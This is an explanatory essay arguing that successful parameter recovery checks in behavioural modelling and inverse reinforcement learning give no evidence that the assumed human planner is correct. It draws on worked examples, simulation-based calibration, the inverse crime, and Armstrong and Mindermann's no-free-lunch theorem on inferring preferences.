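# Why successful parameter recovery cannot validate the assumed model of human rationality

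## What a parameter recovery check does

Parameter recovery is a routine test in behavioural modelling. A researcher chooses values for a model's unknown quantities, uses them to simulate behaviour from the model, fits the same model to the simulated behaviour, and compares the estimates with the original values. Psychologists and neuroscientists run the test on models of learning and choice. Machine learning researchers run it on methods that infer people's goals or biases from their actions. Every such method assumes something about how people get from what they want to what they do, and a successful recovery does not support that assumption. The reason depends on the distinction between what a person wants and how the person acts on it.

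### Wants, planners and behaviour

A hypothetical driver can get to work over a bridge or by a longer road around it. The driver takes the bridge on 88% of dry mornings and also on 88% of icy mornings, when cars skid on it. An observer might conclude that the driver does not mind skidding, or that the driver does not notice the ice.

A *reward function*, R, describes what a person wants by giving a numerical value to each state, action or outcome, here to minutes saved and to skids. A *policy*, π, specifies which action the person takes, or with what probability, in each situation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) connect the two with a *planner*, a function p that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner, also called a *rationality model*, contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality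 and bias. A planner and a reward function together make a *planner-reward pair*, which is *compatible* with a policy π if it produces that policy, p(R) = π.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers reward from behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts it with copying an expert's actions. An IRL algorithm instead searches for the reward function that best explains those actions. This *fitted reward*, written R̂, can then guide decisions in situations where nobody has watched the expert act.

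What counts as the best explanation depends on the planner that the analyst assumes. A common choice is *softmax* choice, also called Boltzmann choice, in which a person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / Σ_b exp(β·V(b))

V(a) is the value of option a, the sum is over all options b, and β is a precision. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person takes the best option more reliably. With two options, the logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in value. Odds of 88 to 12 have a logarithm of about 2, so if β is 1, the bridge on a dry morning is worth about 2 units more to the driver than the long road.

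Let c measure how strongly the driver wants to avoid the risk of skidding. If we assume a planner that takes the ice into account, the bridge's advantage on icy mornings is 2 − c, and c must be zero because the driver crosses just as often as before. If we assume a planner that overlooks the ice, the advantage stays at 2 whatever c is, so c could be 0 or 50. Both accounts fit everything the driver did, and we could not distinguish them by observing a thousand more such mornings. The difference matters because a navigation system that used c = 0 would send the driver over the ice, while one that used c = 50 would not.

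Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, make the general point before fitting IRL models to people who crossed a simulated road or overtook on a simulated highway. Several pairs of reward function and planning process can generate the same behaviour, so anyone who infers the reward has to assume something about how the person plans. (A milder ambiguity remains even under a fixed planner that always picks the best option. Doubling every reward leaves such a planner's choices unchanged, but it leaves the order of preference unchanged too, and Armstrong and Mindermann regard it as unproblematic.)

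When choices play out over time, the planner also needs a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a reward one step later. A reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its size. The value of a course of action is the discounted sum R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on. A repair bill of 100 that arrives five steps after a skid counts as 59 if γ is 0.9, and about 3 if γ is 0.5. A driver who seems not to care about repair bills may care a good deal but discount steeply. In the standard IRL planner, as Kim and colleagues describe it, the person sums discounted reward over all future steps and then makes a softmax choice.

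### The procedure

Applied to a fitted reward, the recovery check has four steps.

1. Fit. Given the observed behaviour and an assumed planner p, find the reward R̂ under which p makes that behaviour most probable.
2. Simulate. Run p with R̂ to produce artificial behaviour, in the same situations and the same quantity as the original.
3. Refit. Estimate the reward from the artificial behaviour, again assuming p.
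4. Compare the new estimate with R̂.

Suppose an analyst of the bridge data assumes the planner that takes ice into account. Step 1 gives c = 0. Steps 2 and 3 give an estimate close to zero, but seldom exactly zero, because the simulated choices are partly random. The standard deviation of the estimate across simulations is about 0.4 with 100 dry and 100 icy mornings, and about 0.04 with 10,000 of each. Because a single estimate can be off by chance, analysts simulate many people or many datasets, then check how well the recovered values correlate with the true ones and whether they err consistently in one direction.

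The true values need not come from a fit to real people. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) gives psychologists and neuroscientists a procedure that works with any known values, and researchers differ in where they get them.

Some researchers simulate their model at the fitted parameter values. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* (2025) did this for its best model, using the experiment's reward schedules and total number of trials, and then refitted the model to the simulated data. Kim and colleagues did the same for part of their model. They built an artificial pedestrian from each participant's fit and had it replay the road scenes that participant had faced. The rank correlation between original and recovered values was 0.90 for the change in planning depth near a vehicle and 0.59 for the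 variability of planning depth across situations. This kind of check tests only whether, if people were as the fitted model describes them, the analyst could have found that out from this much data.

Others draw the true parameter values from a wide range. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (2026) simulated 200 agents with parameters from broad distributions, each making 200 choices. Using a wide range lets researchers check that the estimates change with the true values. A faulty program that always returned the same number would look perfect in a test at a single value if that number happened to be the true one. But a high correlation across a wide range can hide poor recovery in the narrow band where real people's values lie, and the extremes may be absurd. *Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020), a guide to statistical modelling,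 mentions simulated air-pollution data in which the pollution was denser than a black hole.

Wilson and Collins recommend simulating parameter values over the range of the fitted values if there are any, over the range found in earlier studies if the model is already in use, and otherwise over as wide a range as possible. Gelman and colleagues suggest fitting the model to the real data first, then drawing the simulation values from the resulting distribution of plausible parameters. They concede that the statistical properties of this procedure are unclear, but have found it useful.

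### An example with slot machines

Wilson and Collins illustrate the check with a two-armed bandit, a standard laboratory task in which a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. One machine pays out with probability 0.2 and the other with 0.8. The participant does not know these probabilities at the start and has 1,000 trials to learn them.

Their simulated participant keeps a value Q for each machine, starting at zero. After each play, the chosen machine's value moves towards the outcome r (1 for a payout, 0 otherwise) by the rule Q ← Q + α(r − Q), where the learning rate α is between 0 and 1. A softmax rule with precision β then turns the two values into a choice. The unknown parameters, α and β, describe how the participant learns and chooses, while the experimenter sets the payouts. The check works the same way whether the unknown parameters belong to the planner or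 to the reward.

Wilson and Collins drew α evenly from the interval between 0 and 1 and β from an exponential distribution, simulated the 1,000 trials, and estimated both parameters by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the simulated choices most probable. They did this 1,000 times with new values. The fitted values agreed fairly well with the simulated ones overall. Recovery of β was best when β was between 1 and 10, and recovery of both parameters was worse outside that range.

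The softmax formula explains most of this. Suppose the learned values have settled at the true payout rates, 0.6 apart. A participant with β = 1 then picks the better machine about 65 per cent of the time, and one with β = 5 about 95 per cent. At β = 10 the figure is 99.75 per cent, so the participant picks the worse machine two or three times in 1,000 trials, and at β = 20 almost never. An analyst who sees a nearly perfect record can hardly tell 20 from 40. When β is close to zero, choices hardly depend on the learned values, so they reveal little about how the participant learned. Whether this is a problem depends on where real participants fall, which is why Wilson and Collins want the simulated range to cover the fitted one.

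### What a failed recovery points to

Recovery can fail simply because the code contains a mistake. Wilson and Collins say such mistakes are fairly likely in their experience. A program that fits a different model from the one intended will often miss the true parameter values by a wide margin, and a single simulation can be enough to expose the mistake. Gelman and colleagues advise simplifying the model until recovery works and looking for the fault from there.

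A second cause is too little data, or data of the wrong kind. Here the trouble often affects some parameters and spares others. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025) presents a model of how drivers learn which route to take, with a check on 100 simulated datasets that copied the real design of 83 people making 20 choices each. Drivers' initial expectations of travel time came back with correlations of about 0.94 or 0.95, while the softmax precisions managed between 0.78 and 0.89. (The researchers also counted successful recovery as evidence that the model's cognitive assumptions hold for real data, which no simulation from the model can supply.)

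Parameters can also trade off against each other. In the bridge example, the driver's choices on dry mornings determine only the product of β and the difference in value, so a precision of 1 with a difference of 2 predicts exactly the same behaviour as a precision of 4 with a difference of 0.5. The same problem occurs in real experiments. *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* (2022) could not estimate the learning rate independently of the softmax temperature, the inverse of β, because the task design tied the two so closely. It fixed the learning rate at 0.06 for everyone and repeated the analysis with six other rates to see whether the choice mattered. Wilson and Collins recommend checking for such trade-offs by looking at correlations among the recovered parameters. If the simulated values were uncorrelated but the estimates are correlated, the model or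 the experiment is causing the correlation.

A recovery check can show that a measure overestimates what it is meant to measure. Kim and colleagues simulated pedestrians whose mix of planning depths was the same in every situation, so the true variability was zero. The refitted model still gave a median variability of 0.25, compared with 0.43 for pedestrians whose planning did vary. A good part of the measured variability can therefore come from the fitting.

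### Recovering the biases of simulated drivers

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, used recovery to test a method that estimates, from the way people drive, which things on the road they tend to overlook. This problem is much like that of the icy bridge. They reversed the usual arrangement in IRL by taking the reward as given and estimating biases inside the planner.

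In their model a driver forms a simplified picture C of the scene s, containing only some of its objects, and then plans as though nothing else were there. The driver arrives at a given picture with probability proportional to

exp( V(s, π_C) − |C| + H_λ(s, C) )

V(s, π_C) is what the resulting plan would earn in the full scene, and |C| is the number of objects in the picture, which stands for mental effort. The last term represents the biases. In the simpler of two test settings, it multiplies the number of objects of each kind in the picture by a weight λ for that kind, then adds up the results. A negative weight on ice means that ice is left out of the picture more often than its relevance to the journey would justify.

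That setting was a small grid. The driver gained 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and lost 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ended the run. Ice carried no penalty but made the car slip sideways with probability 0.4. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers, with weights for ice, cones and parked cars drawn evenly between −50 and 50, and recorded five trajectories from each driver in each of 25 scenes. Maximum likelihood recovered the ice and cone weights well but the parked-car weight less accurately. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that the value term outweighs the bias, so drivers with quite different weights drive alike.

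In one comparison, Banerjee and colleagues departed from parameter recovery by simulating with one planner and fitting with another. They generated 100 trajectories from a driver biased to ignore ice, then fitted them with an IRL procedure whose planner takes everything into account, including the ice. The procedure was given the true reward and could adjust the precision, the rate of random choice, the discount factor and an extra bonus for driving on ice. Even so, the best-fitting driver was noisier than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original driver had visited two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted one largely avoided one of them. A difference between the planner an analyst assumes and the one the person has is called *misspecification*, and here it produced a visible misfit. However, the researchers had looked for a scene where this would happen,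 and on the icy bridge the wrong planner fits perfectly.

The larger test used ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recordings from real roads. The biases now concerned how other vehicles were placed and moving relative to the driver. The researchers generated 80 trajectories, about 12 minutes of driving, for each of 215 simulated drivers, and the method recovered the weights reliably. The surrounding vehicles followed paths that people had driven, but the driver whose biases the method estimated was always simulated and steered by a pre-trained driving program. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, name validation on human behaviour as an important next step, and leave to later work the case in which reward and bias are both unknown.

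## Why passing the check is not evidence for the rationality model

A simulated driver plans in whatever way the researchers programmed, and a real driver may plan quite differently. If a recovery check returns a reward that was fitted to real driving, the result is not evidence for the assumed planner, though it can look like evidence because the analyst fitted the model to a real person and the model passed a test. The argument for this has three premises.

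1. The check simulates behaviour with the assumed planner p and refits that behaviour with the same p.
2. Given the fitted reward R̂, the result depends on p, the experimental design, the amount of data and the code. It does not depend on the planner the person really has.
3. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

So a pass is no evidence that p is the person's planner.

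The first premise just describes the procedure, and the second follows from it. The analyst uses the person's behaviour only in the fitting step, to compute R̂. Every later step uses only R̂ and p. Suppose two drivers yield the same R̂, but only one plans as p describes. The analyst then runs the same program on the same inputs for both, so the chance of a pass is the same.

The third premise is the usual account of evidence in probability theory. Bayes' rule makes it exact. Writing "p" for the claim that p is the person's planner,

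P(p | pass, R̂) / P(not p | pass, R̂) = [P(p | R̂) / P(not p | R̂)] × [P(pass | p, R̂) / P(pass | not p, R̂)]

The last bracket is the factor by which a pass should change the odds on p. Its two probabilities are equal by the second premise, so the factor is 1. An analyst who thought the odds on p were 2 to 3 before the check should still think so afterwards, even if the pass was hard to achieve.

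### Three planners for the same choices

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a good available now and a different good that arrives one step later. Let the first be worth 1 and the second w. The person takes the later good 62.2% of the time, so the log-odds of choosing it are 0.5.

One analyst assumes a patient softmax planner with γ = 1 and β = 1. The log-odds then equal the difference in value, so w − 1 = 0.5 and w = 1.5. Another analyst keeps the softmax rule but assumes the person discounts, with γ = 0.5. The later good then counts for half its value, so 0.5w − 1 = 0.5 and w = 3.

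A third analyst assumes the *negated planner*, which does with any reward what the patient planner would do with the opposite reward. This analyst sets the first good at −1 and gets −1.5 for the later one. The negated planner reverses both signs and then chooses as a patient person would between 1 and 1.5. On this account the person dislikes both goods, dislikes the later one more, and takes it more often anyway. (If the first good stays at 1, the later one comes out at 0.5, and the person still favours the good they value less.)

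| Assumed planner | Log-odds of taking the later good | Fitted value of the later good | Standard error with 1,000 simulated choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | w − 1 | 1.5 | 0.065 |
| Discounting | 0.5w − 1 | 3 | 0.13 |
| Negated patient | −w − 1 | −1.5 | 0.065 |

All three accounts predict a rate of 62.2%, so they fit the person's choices equally well. Each analyst then runs the recovery check with 1,000 simulated choices. Each simulated choice is the later good with probability 0.622, whichever planner the analyst assumes. If the three analysts used the same random numbers, they would get the same 1,000 choices.

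Suppose the later good is chosen in 640 of the 1,000 simulated choices, so the log-odds in the data are 0.575. The first analyst recovers 1.575, the second 3.15 and the third −1.575. Each estimate is 5% away from the value used to simulate the data, a little over one standard error, so each analyst can report a successful recovery. The standard error of the log-odds is 1/√(n·P·(1 − P)), which is 0.065 when n is 1,000 and P is 0.622. It doubles for the discounter, because any change in the log-odds requires twice the change in w.

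More data would only make each analyst more confident. With 100,000 simulated choices, the standard errors shrink to a tenth of their previous size, and the three estimates are 1.5, 3 and −1.5, with hardly any scatter. At most one of them is right about the person. This example is a small case of Armstrong and Mindermann's general theorem that any behaviour is compatible with many planner-reward pairs.

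A planner can pass the check even when the person's behaviour contradicts it. Suppose the person took the later good on the first 622 of 1,000 trials and the earlier good on the remaining 378. A softmax planner with fixed values makes each choice independently, so it would practically never produce two unbroken runs like these. But the fit depends only on the totals, so the patient analyst still gets w = 1.5. The simulated choices are well mixed, and refitting them returns a value close to 1.5. The order of the real choices is strong evidence against the planner, but the check doesn't use it.

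### Two models of one test

Something similar can happen with real data. In *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes Contributing to Responses*, Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023) studied the race version of the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort faces and words with two keys and tend to make mistakes when the categories sharing a key conflict with their associations. They fitted two models to data from 2,036 people in six datasets and ran a recovery check on each model, counting a correlation above 0.70 between fitted and recovered values as acceptable.

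Both models have a parameter for how well a person can identify the correct response. In the process dissociation procedure, a person who can identify it always gives it. In the quadruple process model, an association can still determine the response unless a process called overcoming bias prevents it. These are incompatible accounts of what happens when someone knows the right key but feels drawn to the wrong one. Yet this parameter passed the check in both models, with a correlation of 0.87 in the quadruple process model and about 0.8 in the process dissociation procedure.

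Elder and colleagues sensibly used both models so that their conclusions would not depend on one set of assumptions, rather than treating the models as rivals. But they compared parameter recovery to internal consistency, the degree to which the items of a questionnaire agree with one another, and wrote that recovery shows whether the measurement of a parameter can be trusted. The comparison is good but supports a weaker conclusion, because the items of a questionnaire can agree perfectly and still measure something other than what the questionnaire is meant to measure. Internal consistency also has an advantage over recovery because researchers compute it from answers that people gave.

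### Does the real person not count for something?

R̂ carries information about the real person it was estimated from. If that person had taken the later good 80% of the time, the three analysts would have estimated 2.39, 4.77 and −2.39 instead. But the analysts had this information as soon as they had fitted their models. Although the check is built on R̂, it adds only random numbers, which contain no information about the person.

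Some parameter values are easier to recover than others. In the slot-machine task of Wilson and Collins, for instance, softmax precisions between 1 and 10 were recovered well, but higher ones were not. Suppose that people who really plan as p describes usually produce fitted values in the easy range, while other people often produce values outside it. Passes will then be more common in the first group, so someone who knew only that the check had passed could reasonably become a little more confident in p. The pass gives the analyst no such reason for confidence, because the analyst already knows R̂ and can see which range it falls in.

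A pass can justifiably raise an analyst's confidence in p in one indirect way. Suppose p fitted real choices better than a rival planner did, but the analyst suspects a bug in the program. A successful recovery makes a bug less likely, so the comparison deserves more weight. The support for p comes from the real choices, and the check only removes a reason to doubt the calculation. If the rival had fitted better, the same pass would have counted against p. In the now-or-later example, a pass cannot raise confidence in p this way, because all three planners fit equally well.

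### What a failure shows

Gelman and colleagues consider it hopeless to expect reasonable inferences from real data if a method cannot recover known values from data that its own model generated. They add that recovering them guarantees nothing about real data.

Because passing the check is not evidence for the assumed model of the planner, failing it is not evidence against that model. For example, a person playing the slot machines might be a softmax chooser with a precision of 40. The check would fail because precisions of 20 and 40 produce nearly the same record of choices, but the model would still be true of that person. In the implicit association data, the parameter for overcoming bias had a recovery correlation of only 0.26. This is a good reason to ignore an individual's score for overcoming bias, but it does not show whether people have such a process.

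*Transsaccadic working memory in healthy ageing and neurodegenerative disease* keeps a model despite weak recovery of one of its parameters. Its 87 participants remembered where coloured squares had appeared while they moved their eyes, and the researchers compared seven models of how such memories decay. They simulated 16 participants using the model that best explained the real responses, then refitted the model to the simulated data. The correlation between true and recovered values was 0.90 for interference between the two remembered squares, but −0.62 for the decay in memory for eye movements. They kept the model because it best explained the real responses, which is consistent with the argument here. But the correlation of −0.62 is still a reason not to read much into one patient's estimated decay, even allowing for how few participants they simulated.

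The same study compares a recovery analysis to a power calculation, which researchers use before an experiment to check whether the planned sample is large enough to detect an effect of a certain size. The calculation assumes that the effect exists, so a favourable result is not evidence that it does.

### How much trust a pass can add

A pass can still make the fitted reward more believable. How much depends on the analyst's *credence* in the planner, meaning the probability the analyst gives to its being right. The probability that R̂ is roughly correct has two parts:

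P(R̂ right) = P(p) × P(R̂ right | p) + P(not p) × P(R̂ right | not p)

The second part covers lucky hits, in which a wrong planner happens to yield the right reward. Setting these aside for now, suppose the analyst has a credence of 0.4 in p. Before the check, the analyst worries about bugs and thin data, and would give R̂ only a 0.6 probability of being right even if p were certain. The overall probability that R̂ is right is therefore 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A thorough and successful check might raise the conditional probability to 0.95, which would raise the overall probability to 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38.

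That is a large improvement for an afternoon of computing. But no further check of this kind can raise the figure above 0.4, however many people the analyst simulates, because it can at most raise the conditional trust to 1. Allowing a 10% chance of a lucky hit when p is wrong adds 0.06 to each of these figures, so the limit becomes 0.46. Independent evidence about the planner changes the credence in p instead. If it doubled that credence to 0.8, the overall figure without lucky hits would be 0.48 even if the conditional trust stayed at 0.6, which is higher than either limit.

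Few researchers think their planner is exactly right, so "p" can reasonably be read here as the claim that p is close enough to the person's planner for the purpose at hand. A recovery check still gives no evidence of how close p is, because the simulated person's planner is always exactly p.

### Why its defenders still want it

Gelman and colleagues give the best reason for running the check. Their reason concerns latent variables, which nobody observes directly, such as a student's ability or the value someone places on a good. With real data, an analyst can compare predicted choices with actual choices but cannot compare the estimate of a latent variable with its true value. Good predictions don't help much when very different parameter values predict nearly the same choices. In a simulation, the analyst sets the true value and can compare the estimate with it. Gelman and colleagues therefore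 say that simulation is arguably the only point at which we can directly check that an inference about latent variables is reliable.

This is right, but the latent variables the analyst has checked belong to a simulated person who has planner p. Gelman and colleagues describe such simulations as an upper bound on what a researcher can learn about a hidden process. If the analyst cannot recover w from a simulated person with a known planner, they are unlikely to recover it from a real person with an unknown one.

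*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* contains the same warning. Wilson and Collins call even a successful recovery a "best-case scenario" and doubt that real behaviour ever matches it, because the mind is probably much more complex than any model a researcher could think up. They offer no easy remedy and advise modellers to be humble when they present results. *A Workflow for Building Computationally Rational Models of Human Behavior* separates parameter recovery from checks of how well the model fits real data, and uses the fit checks to look for flawed assumptions and misapplied theory.

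### Simulation-based calibration

Bayesian statisticians use a related but more demanding check, *simulation-based calibration*, which has the same limit as the recovery check. A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a distribution over the parameter values that seem plausible before the data come in, and updates it on the data to get a *posterior*. To run the check, the analyst draws a true value from the prior, simulates data from it, has the program draw, say, 99 values from the posterior, and counts how many of them lie below the true value. The analyst repeats this many times. If the program works, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. Too many counts near 0 and 99 mean that the computed posteriors are too narrow, and too many in the middle mean that they are too wide.

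*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) introduced this procedure partly because a single recovery can mislead. It describes a program that mistakenly uses variances ten times too large. The resulting posterior is so wide that the true value falls well inside it, and the analyst may conclude that the program works. A correct program can also appear to fail on an unusual dataset. Averaging over many true values exposes the variance error.

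The counts come out even because, once the data are fixed, the true value and the posterior draws have the same distribution. This holds mathematically for any model an analyst can write down, true or false, including the patient planner, the discounter and the negated planner. Talts and colleagues describe the calibration as "limited exclusively to the computational aspect" of an analysis, and recommend testing the model's assumptions by comparing its predictions with the data. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022), a later study of the method, assumes a fixed statistical model throughout.

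A newer version starts from real data, as the recovery check on a fitted reward does. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) draw the true values from the posterior for the observed data, simulate new data from each, and refit the model to the observed and simulated data together. They recommend this because an algorithm may work well on average over the prior but badly in the region that matters for the observed data. The real data determine which region the analyst examines, but the check still tests whether the algorithm computes what the model implies.

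Säilynoja and colleagues also cite the result that a program can pass calibration checks based only on the parameters without using the data. If it returns the prior every time, the counts are even because the true values also came from the prior. Ordinary parameter recovery would detect this program, because its estimates would not change with the true values, but neither test would detect a wrong planner.

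### The inverse crime

Researchers in physics and engineering call testing a method on data generated by its own model an *inverse crime*. The issue arises in *inverse problems*, where they work back from observed effects to hidden causes. *Statistical and Computational Inverse Problems* (Kaipio and Somersalo, 2005) gives the example of a furnace too hot for an ordinary thermometer, whose temperature an engineer might infer from ultrasound echoes. A *forward model* gives the echoes that any temperature would produce, and the engineer has to work backwards from the echoes to the temperature. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same structure, with the reward as the hidden cause and the planner as the forward model.

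Kaipio and Somersalo describe an *inverse crime* as treating the computational model as though it were reality. In practice, researchers commit it when they simulate data with the same model and numerical grid they will use to invert the data, which makes the results "unrealistically optimistic". *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020), a paper on reconstructing asteroid shapes, warns that changing the grid is not enough. The simulation should also differ from the inversion in its noise, its model of how the surface scatters light and its representation of that surface.

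*Noise, Model Mismatch, and the Inverse Crime*, a set of course notes, splits a measurement into the inversion model's prediction, the discrepancy between that prediction and the prediction of the process that generated the data, and noise. In the now-or-later example, suppose the person really discounts by half and values the later good at 3. The patient planner would predict log-odds of 3 − 1 = 2, but the person's true log-odds are 0.5, so the discrepancy is −1.5. The analyst who assumes a patient planner does not know about the discrepancy and explains the low log-odds by inferring w = 1.5 instead of 3. When the same analyst simulates data with the patient planner, the discrepancy is zero by construction, so the test leaves out what made the estimate wrong.

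Wirgin (2018), in *The inverse crime*, points out that the inverse crime can be useful because it can reveal when a problem has more than one solution. For example, if we try to locate a flat mirror from a single measurement of the wave it reflects, we get infinitely many possible positions, spaced half a wavelength apart, even when we simulate and invert with the same model. A second measurement at another frequency identifies the right one. A recovery check is useful in the same way when it shows that two parameters of one planner trade off against each other. But it can only reveal ambiguity within the model. The patient planner gives a single value for w, and its simulations give no sign that a discounter would give 3.

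*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a survey of methods for imaging the body's interior from electrical measurements, supports both views. It describes recovery from the same forward model as a natural first test, whose failure helps diagnose the program, but recommends an independent forward model for any further testing. *AdjointFlow* (2026) partly follows this advice. The researchers trained a method on wave data from one numerical scheme and tested it on data from less accurate schemes. However, all of these schemes approximate the same physics, and physicists have independent grounds for trusting the wave equation. Behavioural scientists have no equally well-established equation for how people choose, and the planner is the part of the model in doubt.

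The scientist can still simulate with one model and fit with another to find out how much a wrong assumption would matter. Gelman and colleagues do this with an imaginary teaching programme that adds exactly 10 points to a student's final exam mark and goes mainly to weaker students. When they simulate final marks that depend linearly on midterm marks, a regression that assumes a linear relation estimates the effect at 9.7 points, give or take 0.8. When they simulate a curved relation and fit the same regression, the estimate drops to 7.3, give or take 0.9. An analyst who ran only the first simulation would not see this error, and would need real students' marks to find out which relation holds among them.

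## The no-free-lunch theorem and the models that survive a recovery check

An analyst might try to infer the planner from behaviour, along with the reward, instead of assuming it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour cannot determine both the planner and the reward, even if the observer knows everything the person would ever do. Their proof uses some odd planners, and the oddest would fail a recovery check. But with the many planners that remain, any reward can fit the behaviour and pass the check.

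### What the observer knows

Armstrong and Mindermann place the person in an environment with a set of states, a finite set of actions and a fixed starting state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. A candidate reward function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each pair of state and action. A policy names only one action for each state, but a state can include everything that has happened so far, so the action can still depend on the past.

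The observer knows the environment and the complete policy, including what the person would do in states that never arise. Further observation would add nothing, since the observer can already predict every action. The observer only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. Every real analyst knows less than this, so none can work out anything from behaviour that this observer cannot.

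### Any reward fits any behaviour

Theorem 1 has two parts. First, for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. Second, for any planner p that can produce π, some reward function R satisfies p(R) = π. To prove the first part, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. The second part just restates what it means for p to be able to produce π.

So the complete policy does not rule out a single reward function. It rules out a planner only if that planner could never have produced the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also put the point in terms of probability. How probable a policy is, given a reward function, depends on the planner:

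P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) · P(p)

We can't compute the sum without P(p), the probability of each planner before observing any behaviour. They regard this as an instance of Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further assumption. Here the "is" is the person's behaviour and the "ought" is the reward function that an assistant should serve.

### Three degenerate explanations

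A driver heads for the bridge every morning, even on Mondays, when the city closes it for maintenance and the driver has to turn back and take the long road. Most of us would conclude that the driver wants to get to work quickly and keeps forgetting about Mondays. Armstrong and Mindermann give three ways to construct a different explanation for this policy or any other, and they call the results degenerate pairs.

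The *indifferent planner*, p_π, returns π for every reward function, and its partner is the reward function that is zero everywhere. The *greedy planner*, p_g, takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its partner is R_π, which gives 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. The *anti-greedy planner*, −p_g, negates the greedy planner by taking the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its partner is −R_π, which gives −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

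| Planner and reward | What the driver wants | What an assistant serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetful planner, reward for saving time | To get to work quickly | Remind the driver on Mondays to take the long road |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | Anything, since all outcomes are equally good |
| Greedy planner, R_π | To head for the bridge, even when it is shut | Make sure the driver heads for the bridge every day |
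| Anti-greedy planner, −R_π | To avoid heading for the bridge | Keep the driver away from the bridge every day |

All four pairs predict the same behaviour every morning. The sensible pair in the top row can also be negated without changing the predicted behaviour. The driver might want to waste as much time as possible, and have a planner that produces the same behaviour from this goal as the forgetful planner produces from the goal of saving time.

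### Half of the maximal regret

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible harm by *regret*, the value that a policy loses compared with the best policy for the person's true reward. Their bound comes from a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) about agents that see a distorted version of their reward. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. If the distortion can take any form, the robot cannot tell whether the shower reading is wrong, or whether that reading is right and the one for baking cakes is wrong.

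The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a true reward of R in one world becomes 1 − R in the other. The distortion in the mirror world first undoes this change, so the robot sees the same readings in both worlds and behaves the same way. Over ten steps, its total true rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to 10. Suppose the best policy in either world would get a total of 10 and the worst would get 0. A robot that gets 7 in one world gets 3 in the other, where its regret is 7. A robot that gets 5 in both worlds has a regret of 5 in each, and no policy can guarantee a lower regret. In general, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

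The argument carries over to preferences, with the planner in place of the distortion and −R as the mirror image of R. The best policy for −R is the worst policy for R, so an assistant's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst values of R, whatever the assistant does. At least one of these regrets is therefore at least half the gap. By Theorem 1, everything the person does is compatible with both R and −R. A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought the argument took little work to transfer from Everitt and colleagues, and recommended that the paper emphasize its results about simplicity more.

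*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a related bound and illustrates it with an agent that can move between two states, only one of which has any value. If we don't know which one, we can do no better than have the agent alternate between them, and we lose half the attainable value whichever state has the value.

These worst-case results do not show that an assistant will usually do badly, and an analyst with sound beliefs about planners may do very well on average. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that existing IRL methods perform close enough to the expert even though they may not find the true reward. That is a good answer if the aim is to do what the expert does, but a system that copies the driver will also drive to a closed bridge every Monday. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that researchers often want the reward so that a system can do better than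 the person.

### Why more observation does not help

When the planner is known, watching the person in more environments can help a great deal. If the driver always took the best route, we could gradually raise a toll on the bridge and see at what price the driver switched. Armstrong and Mindermann explain that watching the person in more environments need not work when the planner is unknown.

A new environment adds behaviour, but the unknown planner has to cover that environment too. We can treat "a Tuesday with a toll of 5" as one more state. The enlarged policy includes what the driver does in that state, and the recipes for degenerate pairs still work on it. The negated planner with the negated reward agrees with the original pair in every possible environment, because (−p)(−R) equals p(R) by definition.

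*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) gives a less artificial example. A person bids for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid one's true valuation. Just before the bid, the announcer mentions a random number, and the bid shifts towards it. This could be *anchoring*, a bias that pulls people's estimates towards numbers they have just heard. Or the person might enjoy naming prices close to such numbers, in which case that closeness is part of the reward.

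The announcer also describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour". Suppose, for illustration, that the person bids 8 for milk and 4 for dark, leaving aside the effect of the random number. The person may prefer milk. Or they may value dark at 8 and milk at 4, but the pleasant word adds 4 to the bid for milk and the unpleasant one takes 4 off the bid for dark. Or the words may change how much the person enjoys the chocolate, which again makes the effect part of the reward. Two accounts of the random number and three of the words give six planner-reward pairs, all of which produce the same bids.

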